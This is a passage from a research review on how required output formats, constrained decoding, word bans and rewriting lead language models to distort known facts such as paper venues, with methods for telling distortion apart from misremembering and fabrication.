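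All eleven models gave fewer false answers with the printed option, at rates between 10 and 56 per cent. Some of the improvement may have come from the shorter lists. "None of these" may also work better than "insufficient_evidence" because it appears in many multiple-choice tests in the models' training data.

Printing "none" as an option also made ten of the eleven models more likely to choose it when the right answer was present. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate of these mistakes rose from 3.2 to 26.8 per cent. Tests of an escape value should therefore check that the model uses it when evidence is missing and does not use it when evidence is available.

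Developers usually have to add escape values themselves. In OpenAI's service for making responses match a schema, described in its guide *Structured Outputs*, every field must be required, but developers can allow null as a value. Under the general rules for such schemas, a fixed-choice list must include null for null to be allowed. The list in OpenAI's example doesn't, so developers should check that the model can return it. OpenAI warns that the model will always try to follow the schema, which can cause hallucinations if the input is unrelated to it. The service has a separate field for refusals, but the guide describes it as being for safety refusals, not for lack of evidence.

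### When the true answer is not an option

A form can also exclude an answer that the model knows. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested this with 1,118 multiple-choice maths questions. For each model, they found the questions it answered correctly in every repeated run, then removed the right option and asked again. The prompt told the models to abstain if no option was valid. Models lost a point for a wrong choice but not for abstaining.

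Models still chose one of the remaining options in a substantial minority of cases. GPT-5 did so for 10.2 per cent of the questions it had reliably solved, Claude Sonnet 5 for 19.4 per cent and GPT-4.1-nano for 45.5 per cent. GPT-5-mini's rate was 12.8 per cent in maths and 42.2 per cent on a smaller set of questions from many subjects, but the two sets differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

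This is some of the closest evidence outside references that models swap a known answer for a permitted one. The models worked out most of these answers instead of recalling them, so the case differs somewhat from moving Autoformer to a journal. A model may also have solved the original question by eliminating wrong options, without otherwise knowing the right answer. Results from Eltahir and colleagues suggest that elimination matters more for weaker models. When they combined the options of several questions on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark that supplied the maths questions, Gemma 4 26B's accuracy fell from 72.5 to 51.8 per cent, while Gemini 3.8 Flash lost only about one point. Elimination is therefore a less likely explanation for the strongest models' errors.

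The wording of the instructions mattered more than the size of the penalty. When Kim and Jung told Gemini 3.0 Flash only about the scoring, it made a forced choice on 31.2 per cent of the questions it had reliably solved. When they also told it to abstain if no option was valid, the rate fell to 9.1 per cent. Changing the penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference. The scoring made guessing fairly attractive, though. A right answer would have earned four points, so with a one-point penalty a guess was worthwhile if the model's estimate of the chance that one of the options was right exceeded 20 per cent.

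### How constrained decoding can replace a known fact

The models in that experiment could abstain. Constrained decoding can remove that choice and replace a true answer mechanically. At each step, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero. It then divides the probability of each permitted token by the total probability of all permitted tokens, so that they add up to 1 again:

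*P*(token, with the format enforced) = *P*(token) / total *P* of permitted tokens.

Take an invented example in which a model has reached the venue field for a NeurIPS paper and, for simplicity, each venue is a single token. The schema accepts only three journals, which have a total probability of 0.10:

| Venue | Model's probability | Calculation | Probability with the format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
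| NeurIPS | 0.90 | Forbidden | 0 |
| Journal A | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Journal B | 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Journal C | 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.10 | 0.10 |

The model gave the right venue a probability of 0.9, but the output is certain to be wrong. A false answer has replaced the correct one without any decision to deceive. Readers can't tell this from the finished record, because "Journal A" looks the same whether the model originally gave it a probability of 0.05 or 0.95.

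How much an escape value helps depends on the probability the model gives it. If NeurIPS had a probability of 0.88 and null had 0.02, the permitted tokens, including null, would add up to 0.12. The model would then write null one time in six (0.02 / 0.12) and a false journal the other five times. Something similar may explain why the five open models in *PhantomFill* hardly ever wrote an escape value when they could have.

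Real venue names take several tokens, so a schema can lead the model to output the less likely of two permitted names. The full name of NeurIPS includes "Neural Information Processing Systems", which shares its first word with the journal *Neural Networks*. Suppose the model gives "Neural" a probability of 0.90 as the first word and "IEEE" 0.10. After "Neural", it gives "Information" 0.99 and "Networks" 0.01. If the schema accepts only *Neural Networks* and one IEEE journal, the model's probabilities make the IEEE journal about eleven times as likely (0.10 against 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009). But the software allows "Neural", because a permitted name starts with it, and then blocks "Information". The output is therefore *Neural Networks* 90 per cent of the time. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes this kind of decoding as myopic, since it checks each token without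 accounting for where the permitted ones lead.

Constrained decoding isn't always harmful. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that the method can't make a correct answer less likely, provided that the schema permits that answer and the prompt, output format and earlier reasoning stay the same. The formula divides the answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, which can't reduce it. If the schema in the example had accepted both NeurIPS and Journal A, the probability of NeurIPS would have risen from 0.90 to 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95.

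Enforcing a format can also coincide with worse answers even when the format allows the right one, because the model may not get to work through the problem first. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model solving 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 with constrained decoding. The model answered 27, which is the value of 2*x* − 1, an intermediate step. The schema would have accepted the correct answer, 14.

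The model would normally have begun with a word such as "Ok", but the software made it start with an opening brace, to which it had assigned a very low probability. When Reddy and colleagues let it write a draft before filling in the schema, it gave the right answer. Across six models and four sets of problems, drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9 to 43.5 per cent. This doesn't contradict the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, because a draft changes the text that comes before the answer. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, also found that constrained decoding pushed models into lower-probability output. The accuracy of instruction-tuned models often fell on generation tasks but stayed stable on classification tasks.

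Constrained decoding probably didn't cause the distortions in the journal-only experiment. Both models often wrote conference names in the "journal" field, so nothing was blocking those names. Constrained decoding would be more likely to cause distortions in a library database with a fixed list of journals.

### Rewriting a supplied text

A model can alter a claim even when it doesn't have to recall it from memory. *From 'May' to 'Is'* tested whether models preserve a text's level of certainty when they rewrite it. In one of its examples, a radiology report gives chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, stated in its paraphrase that the disease was the cause.

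The researchers gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. They asked for a paraphrase of each sentence, and also for a *New York Times* version of the scientific findings and a simplified version of the radiology sentences for patients. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each original with its rewrite, without knowing which was which, and judged which sounded more certain. These are the percentages of rewrites in which the certainty changed:

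| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of the models made claims more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. But GPT-5.4-nano and Llama did both about equally often on the scientific findings, and Llama more often made the radiology sentences less certain.

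The rates include slight changes, which people often disagree about. When 129 people judged 240 of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini matched the human consensus better than the average person did (a correlation of 0.47 against 0.34), so the overall rates are more reliable than its judgment of any one sentence.

Every model made more changes when asked for newspaper style, the closest thing to a constraint in the study. Claude and Gemini tended to replace cautious wording with phrases typical of science journalism, such as saying that scientists had "discovered" something. By the same measure, 23.9 per cent of the matching news sentences written by people also differed in certainty from the original findings, although those writers may have had different information and aims.

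Style can't be the whole explanation, because plain paraphrasing also changed many of the claims. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between a model's prior confidence in a claim and whether it strengthened or weakened that claim. Instructions to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same certainty reduced the average rate of changed claims from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent for news and from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent for paraphrases. The remaining changes strengthened claims about as often as they weakened them.

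Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 per cent of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase. The share rose to 40 per cent after five paraphrases, each based on the one before. With the scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first rewrite.

### Leaving things out to obey a word ban

Some constraints make a model leave out content without adding anything false. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave models 40 ordinary requests, such as how to write an effective research paper, and added trivial bans on commas, the word "the" or other common features of text. Banning commas cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average response from 685 tokens to 297.

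GPT-4o compared the restricted answers with unrestricted ones and rated them less comprehensive, by 17 per cent for Mistral-7B, 26 per cent for Llama, 48 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B and 31 per cent for the commercial model GPT-4o-mini. These ratings may partly reflect a bias towards longer answers, but cutting an explanation in half will usually remove something useful.

The models could often write a fuller answer without the banned item. When they first answered freely and then rewrote the result to remove it, they kept 59 to 96 per cent of the original length, compared with 13 to 52 per cent when the ban applied from the start. Qwen was a partial exception, as some of its comma-free rewrites had fewer than five words. Base models, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, showed no consistent loss. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction training makes models depend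 on a narrow set of answer templates, which a small ban can disrupt.

Omissions are hard to notice without a fuller answer for comparison. When a judge rated Llama's answers one at a time, the bans appeared to reduce quality by only 3.5 per cent, but comprehensiveness fell by 23.4 per cent when the same judge saw both versions. Fact-checking the shorter answer may not reveal what is missing, because every sentence in it can be true.

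### Which effects remain in newer commercial models

People often complain that required formats make models worse at solving problems. Lee and colleagues call this the format tax and measured it in ten models, using maths, science and logic questions whose correct answers all fitted the required format. In six open models, asking for an answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing the format with constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6.

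Three of the four commercial models had no such loss on average when a format was requested but not enforced. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points for both GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, but fell by 5.2 points for the older GPT-5-nano. Structured output therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, although four models are too few to show that commercial models in general avoid the loss.

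One exception was GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy in maths, which fell 59.4 points from 88.9 per cent when XML was enforced. The model sometimes filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", instead of doing the calculation. JSON caused no similar problem, probably because OpenAI had trained the model mainly for that format.

A model can be free of the format tax and still give false answers when the truth doesn't fit the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy when answering in JSON, yet it fabricated reactions to 58 per cent of the *PhantomFill* posts when given a JSON schema with escape values. GPT-5.5, which fabricated sentiments, and Claude Sonnet 5, which made forced choices, are also fairly recent, so at least some recent models still have these problems after the format tax has disappeared.

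Larger models also change the certainty of findings. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 55.7 per cent of the findings it rewrote as news, compared with 74.8 per cent for Haiku. GPT-5.4 did no better than its much smaller nano version (46.1 against 44.3 per cent), and the rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash was 69.5 per cent.

It is less clear whether newer models still leave things out when they have to avoid a word. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that commercial models resist the format tax but not the effects of word bans. But they tested only one commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, which is older than all four in the format-tax study, so its age could explain the difference.

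## How to tell distortion, misremembering and fabrication apart

To find out whether a model changed a venue it knew, guessed one it had never learned or invented the whole paper, a tester has to check the record against real publications and then question the model again. The checks work best in this order:

| Step | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for the real item | Nothing matches | Distortion and misremembering, if the search was thorough |
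| | One item matches | Fabrication of the whole record |
| 2. Compare each field with every legitimate version of the item | All fields match one version | Any error |
| 3. Ask whether the wrong value serves the constraint | It doesn't | Distortion of that field |
| 4. Ask the model again several times without the constraint | It is nearly always right | Misremembering |
| | It is nearly always wrong | Distortion |
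| 5. Restore the constraint and repeat | Errors are no more common than before | The constraint as the cause |
| | Errors are much more common | An ordinary slip as the likely cause |

### Checking the record

A search should use more than the title. In the journal-only experiment, Niimi's student checkers searched Google Scholar for each generated title and wrote "Not found" if no relevant paper came up. Such a search can miss a real paper if the model garbled its title, which makes fabrication look more common than it is. Searching by author and year, or checking the stated pages of the journal, will catch some of these cases.

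A working link is weak evidence that a reference is genuine unless other details point to the same paper. Ansari describes a reference that credits Alex Wang and four other people with a 2021 paper on few-shot learning. Its preprint number works but belongs to a paper with a different title and different authors. Ansari coded 33 of the 100 references as having this kind of mismatch, usually alongside other faults.

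An unsuccessful search isn't conclusive either. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references that had no match in three scholarly databases, and eight turned out to be real.

Once the item is found, all the fields should match the same version, such as the preprint, the conference paper or a later journal article. If the year comes from the preprint and the pages from the conference proceedings, the model has mixed up true details rather than invented false ones. It also helps to check whether the wrong values all belong to another paper by the same authors, as in the cancer article that Rao and Callison-Burch traced.

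A wrong value helps meet a constraint only if the true value would have broken it. This is true of the false venue given for Autoformer, but not of the wrong year and volume given for "Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks". If the prompt had asked for articles published by 2021, however, changing the year from 2023 to 2021 would have helped meet that constraint. Anyone checking such an error therefore needs to see the prompt, and readers of a published paper usually can't.

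Passing this test doesn't prove distortion, because a guessed journal would pass it too.

### Asking the model again

The tester should ask each question in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Each question gives the paper's authors and title and asks, in different words, where the paper appeared. Models learn some fields of a reference better than others. A model may have learned a paper's title but not its venue, so each disputed field needs its own test. The tester should use the same model version and reasoning setting as when the error occurred, again without search access.

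The free and constrained prompts should also either both allow "I don't know" or both leave it out. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested two open models on factual questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36 per cent of the questions answered wrongly were ones the model got confidently wrong however the researchers worded them. When the instructions also allowed "I don't know", this fell to 4 per cent, and the model expressed uncertainty about most of the others. If only the free prompt allowed this reply, a comparison could measure the effect of the permission instead of the effect of the journals-only rule.

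When the tester restores the constraint, a model that chooses its own papers may never mention the disputed one again. The tester can avoid this by supplying a partly completed record, with the authors, year and title filled in, and asking the model to finish it under the journals-only rule. The unconstrained version would be the same record with a field called "venue" and no rule. Because the model can't switch to a genuine journal article, this test will probably produce more distortions than ordinary use would. It can show that the constraint changes the answer, but not how often this happens in practice.

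### A worked example

Suppose a tester does this for two conference papers, with ten free answers and ten constrained answers for each. The counts are invented:

| Answer | Paper A, free | Paper A, journals only | Paper B, free | Paper B, journals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right venue | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| False journal | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Wrong conference | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **Error rate** | **10%** | **60%** | **80%** | **80%** |

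The constrained answers contain six false journals for each paper, but they are not enough to tell which of the twelve are distortions. The free answers provide a baseline, which is how often the model gets the venue wrong without the rule. For paper A, the rule raised the error rate from 10 to 60 per cent, so the model usually knew the venue and often replaced it. The rule did not change the error rate for paper B. The model rarely knew that paper's venue, so its false journals are best described as misremembering.

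The share of constrained errors that the rule accounts for is

(constrained error rate − free error rate) / constrained error rate.

This gives (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.60, or about 83 per cent, for paper A and zero for paper B. The formula assumes that the rule never corrects an answer that would otherwise have been wrong, and it describes the errors as a group. If the original record put paper A in a journal, that error was probably a distortion, but there is roughly a one-in-six chance that the model would have got the venue wrong even without the rule.

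Ten attempts under each prompt are barely enough, because a difference between one error and six gives a p-value of about 0.06 on Fisher's exact test and could still be due to chance. With 20 attempts per prompt and the same error rates, the p-value falls to about 0.002.

The free answers are the control missing from Niimi's study. Without them, his 59 relabelled papers could be any mixture of As and Bs.

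Some papers will fall between these two. If the model gave the right venue in five of ten free answers but only two of ten constrained ones, the rule would account for three of the eight constrained errors, though the tester couldn't tell which three.

### The WACK method

The comparison of free and altered prompts comes from WACK ("Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge"), a method Simhi and colleagues introduced in 2024 in the same study as the Arctic fox example. They tested three small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) on two large sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

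Simhi and colleagues first asked the model each question six times, after three sample questions with correct answers. The model gave one answer by always choosing the most likely next token (greedy decoding). It gave the other five by sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which allows some variation but still favours likely tokens. The researchers treated the model as knowing the fact if all six answers were right, and as not knowing it if none was.

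They left out questions with between one and five right answers, because the cause of an error is harder to establish for these. Only about 5 per cent of the questions were affected, so the omission probably made little difference to their results. It could matter more for references, where weak memories of a venue seem common. The low temperature also makes this middle group smaller. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.84 and 0.16, so the model looks more consistent than it would if sampled at its original probabilities.

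For the facts that a model knew, the researchers then changed the prompt in four ways. These are the shares of known answers that it got wrong:

| Change to the prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to be accurate | 4–5% | 8–12% |
| A plea for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous speaker or an elderly grandmother | 4–6% | 9–13% |
| A story with typos about two students who only need to pass a test | 4–6% | 9–14% |
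| Three earlier questions with false answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H | 11–18% | 16–24% |

To check that the two groups differed, Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to answer accurately regardless of any problems in the text. It corrected between 9 and 51 per cent of the errors on known facts, but only 1 to 3 per cent of those on unknown facts. Some difference was inevitable, since the second group consisted of questions the model had failed six times in a row, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the labels mark a useful distinction.

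WACK has no baseline like the free error rate in the worked example. A model that gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time has a 53 per cent chance of getting six out of six right, so some "known" facts would produce errors even if the prompt stayed the same. The first three altered prompts also contained one sample question instead of three, which could have affected the answers. In a separate check on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, different ways of testing knowledge agreed on more than 92 per cent of the labels on average, but agreement fell to about 80 per cent when the prompt had no sample questions.

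In their follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues added prompts that resembled ordinary requests, and the models still got 4 to 11 per cent of known answers wrong. Almost any rewording seems to make a model get a few known answers wrong. Someone testing the effect of a journals-only rule should therefore compare a prompt that includes the rule with one of similar length and style that doesn't.

### Signs inside the model

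Researchers can also look for signs of knowledge in an open model's internal activity. For WACK, Simhi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each model's activity at the last token of its answer. The classifier had to distinguish right answers, errors on known facts and errors on unknown facts. It was similar to the probes that Chen and colleagues used on references.

The classifier was right 60 to 70 per cent of the time when the errors followed false sample answers and about 50 per cent of the time with the milder prompts, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Internal activity therefore contains some information about the kind of error, but the classifier is wrong too often to diagnose a single reference.

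A simpler classifier, which only separated right answers from errors on known facts, also worked on kinds of prompt it wasn't trained on, though its performance fell by about 5 per cent on average. But models that knew the same facts tended to make errors on different questions, so the classifier needs separate training data for each model. In Mistral, a classifier could predict some of these errors from the model's internal activity at the end of the question, before the model started to answer.

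*HACK* also checked the knowledge labels using models' internal activity. Simhi and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's activity on right and wrong answers, then added this difference to its activity while it answered new questions. This technique, called steering, gives the model no new facts. It corrected 13 to 21 per cent of errors on supposedly known facts and 5 to 7 per cent on supposedly unknown ones. The higher rate for known facts supports the distinction between the groups, but steering failed to correct roughly four-fifths or more of the errors in that group, so it can't confirm the label for any particular fact.

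Outsiders can't use any of these methods to study GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. The companies don't release the models' internal activity, so the only evidence outsiders have is what the models write.

### Tests on larger models

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, made a similar comparison with four much larger commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2, which was also used in the journal-only experiment. They paired scientists with similar careers and wrote a description that broadly fitted both, then added a fact that ruled one out. In their illustrative example, the description is of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, and the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. They also asked each model about the decisive fact for each scientist separately.

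On 2,925 questions, the models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5 and 37.2 per cent of the time. In 36 to 80 per cent of these errors, depending on the model and its reasoning setting, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included full profiles of the two scientists, the error rate fell to between zero and 3.4 per cent. The models could compare facts given in the prompt, but had trouble recalling the right ones while choosing.

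The upper figure of 80 per cent is not directly comparable with WACK's 24 per cent because the two have different denominators. WACK gives errors as a share of known facts, whereas Hu and colleagues give known facts as a share of errors. The second figure will be high for any model that knows nearly everything. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro at its lower reasoning setting answered both separate questions correctly for 97 per cent of the items. It got only 2 per cent of those items wrong, but they accounted for 78 per cent of its errors.

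By WACK's measure, the range across all the models is 2 to 34 per cent. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 erred on 8 per cent of the items it knew, and at high effort on 6 per cent. So at least one model in Niimi's experiment sometimes gives wrong answers when it has the relevant facts. But these errors are not distortions, because the decisive fact was part of the question rather than a rule about the form of the answer.

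Other recent work defines knowledge differently. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as known if the model answers each of four questions about it correctly in more than half of eight samples, drawn at a temperature of 1. Kim and colleagues count a fact as accessible if the model gives the right answer under any rewording, instruction or sampling setting they try.

These standards would classify the two invented papers differently. The percentages below are the chance that each paper would count as known, assuming that the model's true accuracy is 90 per cent for paper A and 20 per cent for paper B, whatever the question's wording:

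| Standard | What counts as knowing | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WACK | Six right answers out of six | 53% | Almost 0% |
| Calderon and colleagues | More than half of eight answers right, on each of four questions | 98% | Almost 0% |
| Kim and colleagues, with ten rewordings | At least one right answer | Almost 100% | 89% |

A single right answer is too little evidence that a model knew a fact and distorted it. Among the errors that Kim and colleagues call accessible, one model answered the typical question correctly under only 17 per cent of rewordings, and the other under 13 per cent. These errors are mostly cases like paper B. WACK's standard is too strict, since it would discard a paper like A almost half the time. Comparing error rates with and without the constraint requires no cut-off.

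Kim and colleagues wrote 30 rewordings of each question and found that about ten were enough to reproduce most of the labels from the full set. They also note that failing every rewording never proves the fact is missing, because the next wording might succeed, so their count of inaccessible facts is an upper limit. Similarly, in the procedure here, ten wrong free answers make distortion very unlikely but can't rule it out.

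### Why semantic entropy misses stable errors

Repeated questions can also provide a warning sign when nobody has looked up the right answer. Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues used to detect confabulations, is based on how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The tester samples several answers, puts those with the same meaning into groups and, in the simplest version, calculates

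semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. "NeurIPS" and "Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems" would belong to the same group, so a change of wording doesn't raise the score. A high score suggests that the model is guessing.

In the worked example, the free answers for paper A split 9 to 1 and score 0.33. If all six false answers named the same journal, the constrained answers would split 6 to 4 and score 0.67, which correctly suggests a problem. But if the journals-only rule made the model name that journal all ten times, the score would be zero, and the false answers would look more reliable than the mostly correct free ones.

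Niimi points out this limit, which follows from how the measure works. The measure would still catch a distortion that varied between attempts, such as an IEEE journal on one and *Neural Networks* on the next. A stable distortion shows up only when we compare prompts and find that the model consistently writes "NeurIPS" without the rule and a journal name with it.

Stable errors on known facts are fairly common, at least in small models. In *HACK*, models made between 9 and 43 per cent of their errors on known facts with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. These errors were also more likely than other errors on known facts to recur under a different prompt. When Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by semantic entropy on Natural Questions, the overlap between prompts was 13 to 27 per cent for high-certainty errors and 4 to 10 per cent for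 random samples. Gemma-2-27B made its errors with at least as much certainty as Gemma-2-9B.

The scientist questions were an even harder test. Hu and colleagues measured how well several methods could separate wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They used answers from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | All questions | Questions where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|
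| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Best method based on internal activity | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Comparing the answer with both scientists' profiles | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Semantic entropy was barely better than chance. The last method had information that the others lacked, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows that a checker learns much more by consulting a source than by measuring the model's uncertainty.

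The best warning sign also seems to depend on the error. Kim and colleagues compared 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Methods that looked for expressions of doubt in the text were the best at finding answers where the model said it was unsure, but the worst at finding confident errors that no rewording could correct. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that used the model's internal activity were the best at finding these persistent errors.

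Repetition is more useful for detecting invented papers, because inventions tend to change from one attempt to the next. When one of Naser's ten models gave the same reference in at least two of three runs, the reference matched a real paper 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.6 per cent for references that appeared only once. Likewise, titles that three or more models gave matched a real paper 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 16.5 per cent for titles from only one model. But he did not check the venue when matching, so a real paper repeatedly cited with the same wrong journal would still have counted as a match.

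### Why one count finds 6 per cent fabrication and another 66

Without access to the prompts or the models, auditors have to classify false references by how much they differ from real ones. The results depend heavily on how different a reference must be to count as fabricated. Naser classified 6.0 per cent of his failed references as outright fabrications and concluded that models mostly distort real references. Ansari classified 66 of the 100 false references from NeurIPS 2025 papers as total fabrications and concluded that models mostly invent references.

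Naser compared each reference with the closest entry in three databases and gave it a score out of 100. The title was worth up to 60 points, depending on the share of words in common, while the authors and year were worth up to 20 each. A reference with at least 80 points counted as real. He divided the 29,028 that fell short into four groups:

| Score | Naser's label | Share of failed references |
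|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | Probable real | 58.3% |
| 50–64 | Near miss | 31.0% |
| 30–49 | Distant chimera | 4.7% |
| Below 30 | Fabrication | 6.0% |

It's very hard for an invented reference to score below 30. A real author and the right year for one of that author's papers give 40 points, even if the title shares no words with any real one. If the invented title and that paper's title each have eight words and share four of them, the overlap is 4 out of 12 different words, which adds 20 points. The total of 60 classifies the nonexistent paper as a near miss. Without a matching author, the right year and a quarter of the title words in common would still give 35 points, enough to keep a reference out of the fabrication group. Partial matches like these must often occur by chance in databases this large.

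If every failed reference scoring below 50 points counted as fabricated, the fabricated share would be 10.7 per cent. Raising the cutoff to 65 would increase it to 41.7 per cent.

When Naser had GPT-4.1-mini check 75 references from the top group, "probable real", on the web, 71 were genuine. If that holds for the whole group, more than half of what he calls hallucinated references point to real papers. Without the group, outright fabrications would make up 14.4 per cent of the hallucinated references instead of 6.0 per cent.

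Ansari's definition of total fabrication looks stricter because it requires "zero overlap with any real scholarly work", but he doesn't apply it literally. One of his examples, a reference to a paper on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe", names a real IEEE journal, and another has a working preprint number that belongs to a different paper. In practice, he seems to use the category for references that, as a whole, resemble no particular publication. Naser's score would probably put many of these among the near misses or distant chimeras, because parts of them match something real. Ansari was the only person who classified the references, and he acknowledges that the line between total fabrication and partly corrupted details can be unclear.

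The samples differ as much as the definitions. Naser's references came straight from ten models, and he kept everything that failed to match. Ansari's came from published papers, whose authors had presumably corrected or removed some errors. The detection company GPTZero then scanned 4,841 papers for references its software could not verify, and its staff kept only those they judged to be probable hallucinations. This process would be less likely to keep a real reference with a wrong year or missing author than an invented one, so Ansari's sample leans towards fabrication. Its 100 references also came from only 53 papers, one of which supplied 13.

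The models probably matter too. In Naser's audit, 37 per cent of GPT-5-mini's failed references and 29 per cent of GPT-5-nano's were distant chimeras, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for nearly all the other models. Nobody knows which models produced the references in the NeurIPS papers.

Neither count measures how often models distort facts to meet a constraint. Ansari couldn't know what the authors had asked for. Naser did set a constraint in half of his requests for references, asking for advances from 2020 to 2025, but his scoring would hide the clearest distortions. If a model changed the date of a 2017 paper to 2021 to fit the range and got the title and authors right, the reference would still score 80 points and count as real.

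## What each error does to reliability, and what reduces it

Someone who looks up a fabricated reference usually finds that the paper doesn't exist. A distorted reference leads to a real paper, so a quick search can make it look more trustworthy than it is. The harm depends on what the reader needs. The wrong venue for Autoformer won't stop anyone from finding and reading the paper, but someone compiling a review of journal articles would include it by mistake. When a model changes a detail to satisfy a rule, it falsifies the detail the user was relying on to filter the results.

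In Niimi's hypothetical example from law, a user asks for a binding precedent, and the model presents a real lower-court ruling as a Supreme Court decision. A search for the case name would find a real case, but the ruling wouldn't have the authority the user needs. Confirming which court issued it could also be difficult, because one dispute can produce rulings from several courts under similar names, just as one paper can exist as a preprint and a journal article.

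Niimi offers this as a hypothetical scenario to investigate. Qwen3 8B's radiology paraphrase is a recorded error of a similar kind, although no rule required the change. Anyone who looked up the original report would find that it exists and mentions lung disease, but they would have to compare the wording to notice that the paraphrase had turned a possible explanation into a definite one.

### Why an existence check passes a distortion

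In an existence check, a person or program looks for a matching item. In a field check, they also compare each detail with the published record. The verification algorithm İlter used is mainly an existence check. It compares the cited title with titles in scholarly databases and returns "Verified" if it finds one that scores at least 85 out of 100 for similarity. It also tests any identifier in the reference, but not the journal or conference. That is reasonable for finding invented papers, but the relocated Autoformer reference would pass.

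A reference with a correct identifier can still be wrong. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) looked for false references in published papers on computing education. One reference credited "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox. The title, venue and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) were correct, but none of the three people named wrote the paper.

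The team confirmed 30 false references. Thirteen matched no publication, while the other 17 had a real title but false authors, and sometimes other false details. A title search would have exposed only the 13. The study can't show how often published references name the wrong venue, because the team looked for mismatched authors or titles they couldn't find. They would have missed a reference with the right title and authors but the wrong venue.

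Checking whether each reference exists would still leave distorted ones, by Niimi's counts. After excluding references that name a conference or arXiv, and then the invented ones, 190 references from GPT-5.2 with reasoning remain, of which 27 (14 per cent) are distorted. For Gemini, 155 remain, of which 32 (21 per cent) are distorted.

A field check must find the right paper before it can compare anything, and false details in the reference can prevent that. The checking tool *sciwrite-lint* (2026) therefore searches using only the title and the first author's surname, and collects up to ten candidates. It doesn't filter by year, because a wrong year in the reference would exclude the real paper. It then scores the candidates' titles, authors and years, and uses the venue only to break ties. This works well for identifying Autoformer, but someone still has to compare the venue after the tool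 finds the paper.

Errors that get past these checks can last. As *CheckIfExist* (2026) points out, reference managers store whatever details they receive without verifying them.

### How well checkers detect each altered field

*CiteAudit* tested checkers on 3,586 correct references and 2,500 altered ones. The altered set had 1,000 false titles, 1,000 false author lists and 500 errors in other details, such as venues, years and identifiers. It reports results for the set as a whole:

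| System | Altered references caught, of 2,500 | Correct references wrongly flagged, of 3,586 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2,284 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,475 | 3,364 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,879 | 511 |
| *CiteAudit*'s own system | 2,500 | 167 |

Claude caught almost every false reference, but only by flagging 94 per cent of the correct ones too. GPT-5.2 looks excellent on this set, but it wrongly flagged nearly half of the correct references in a second set drawn from real manuscripts.

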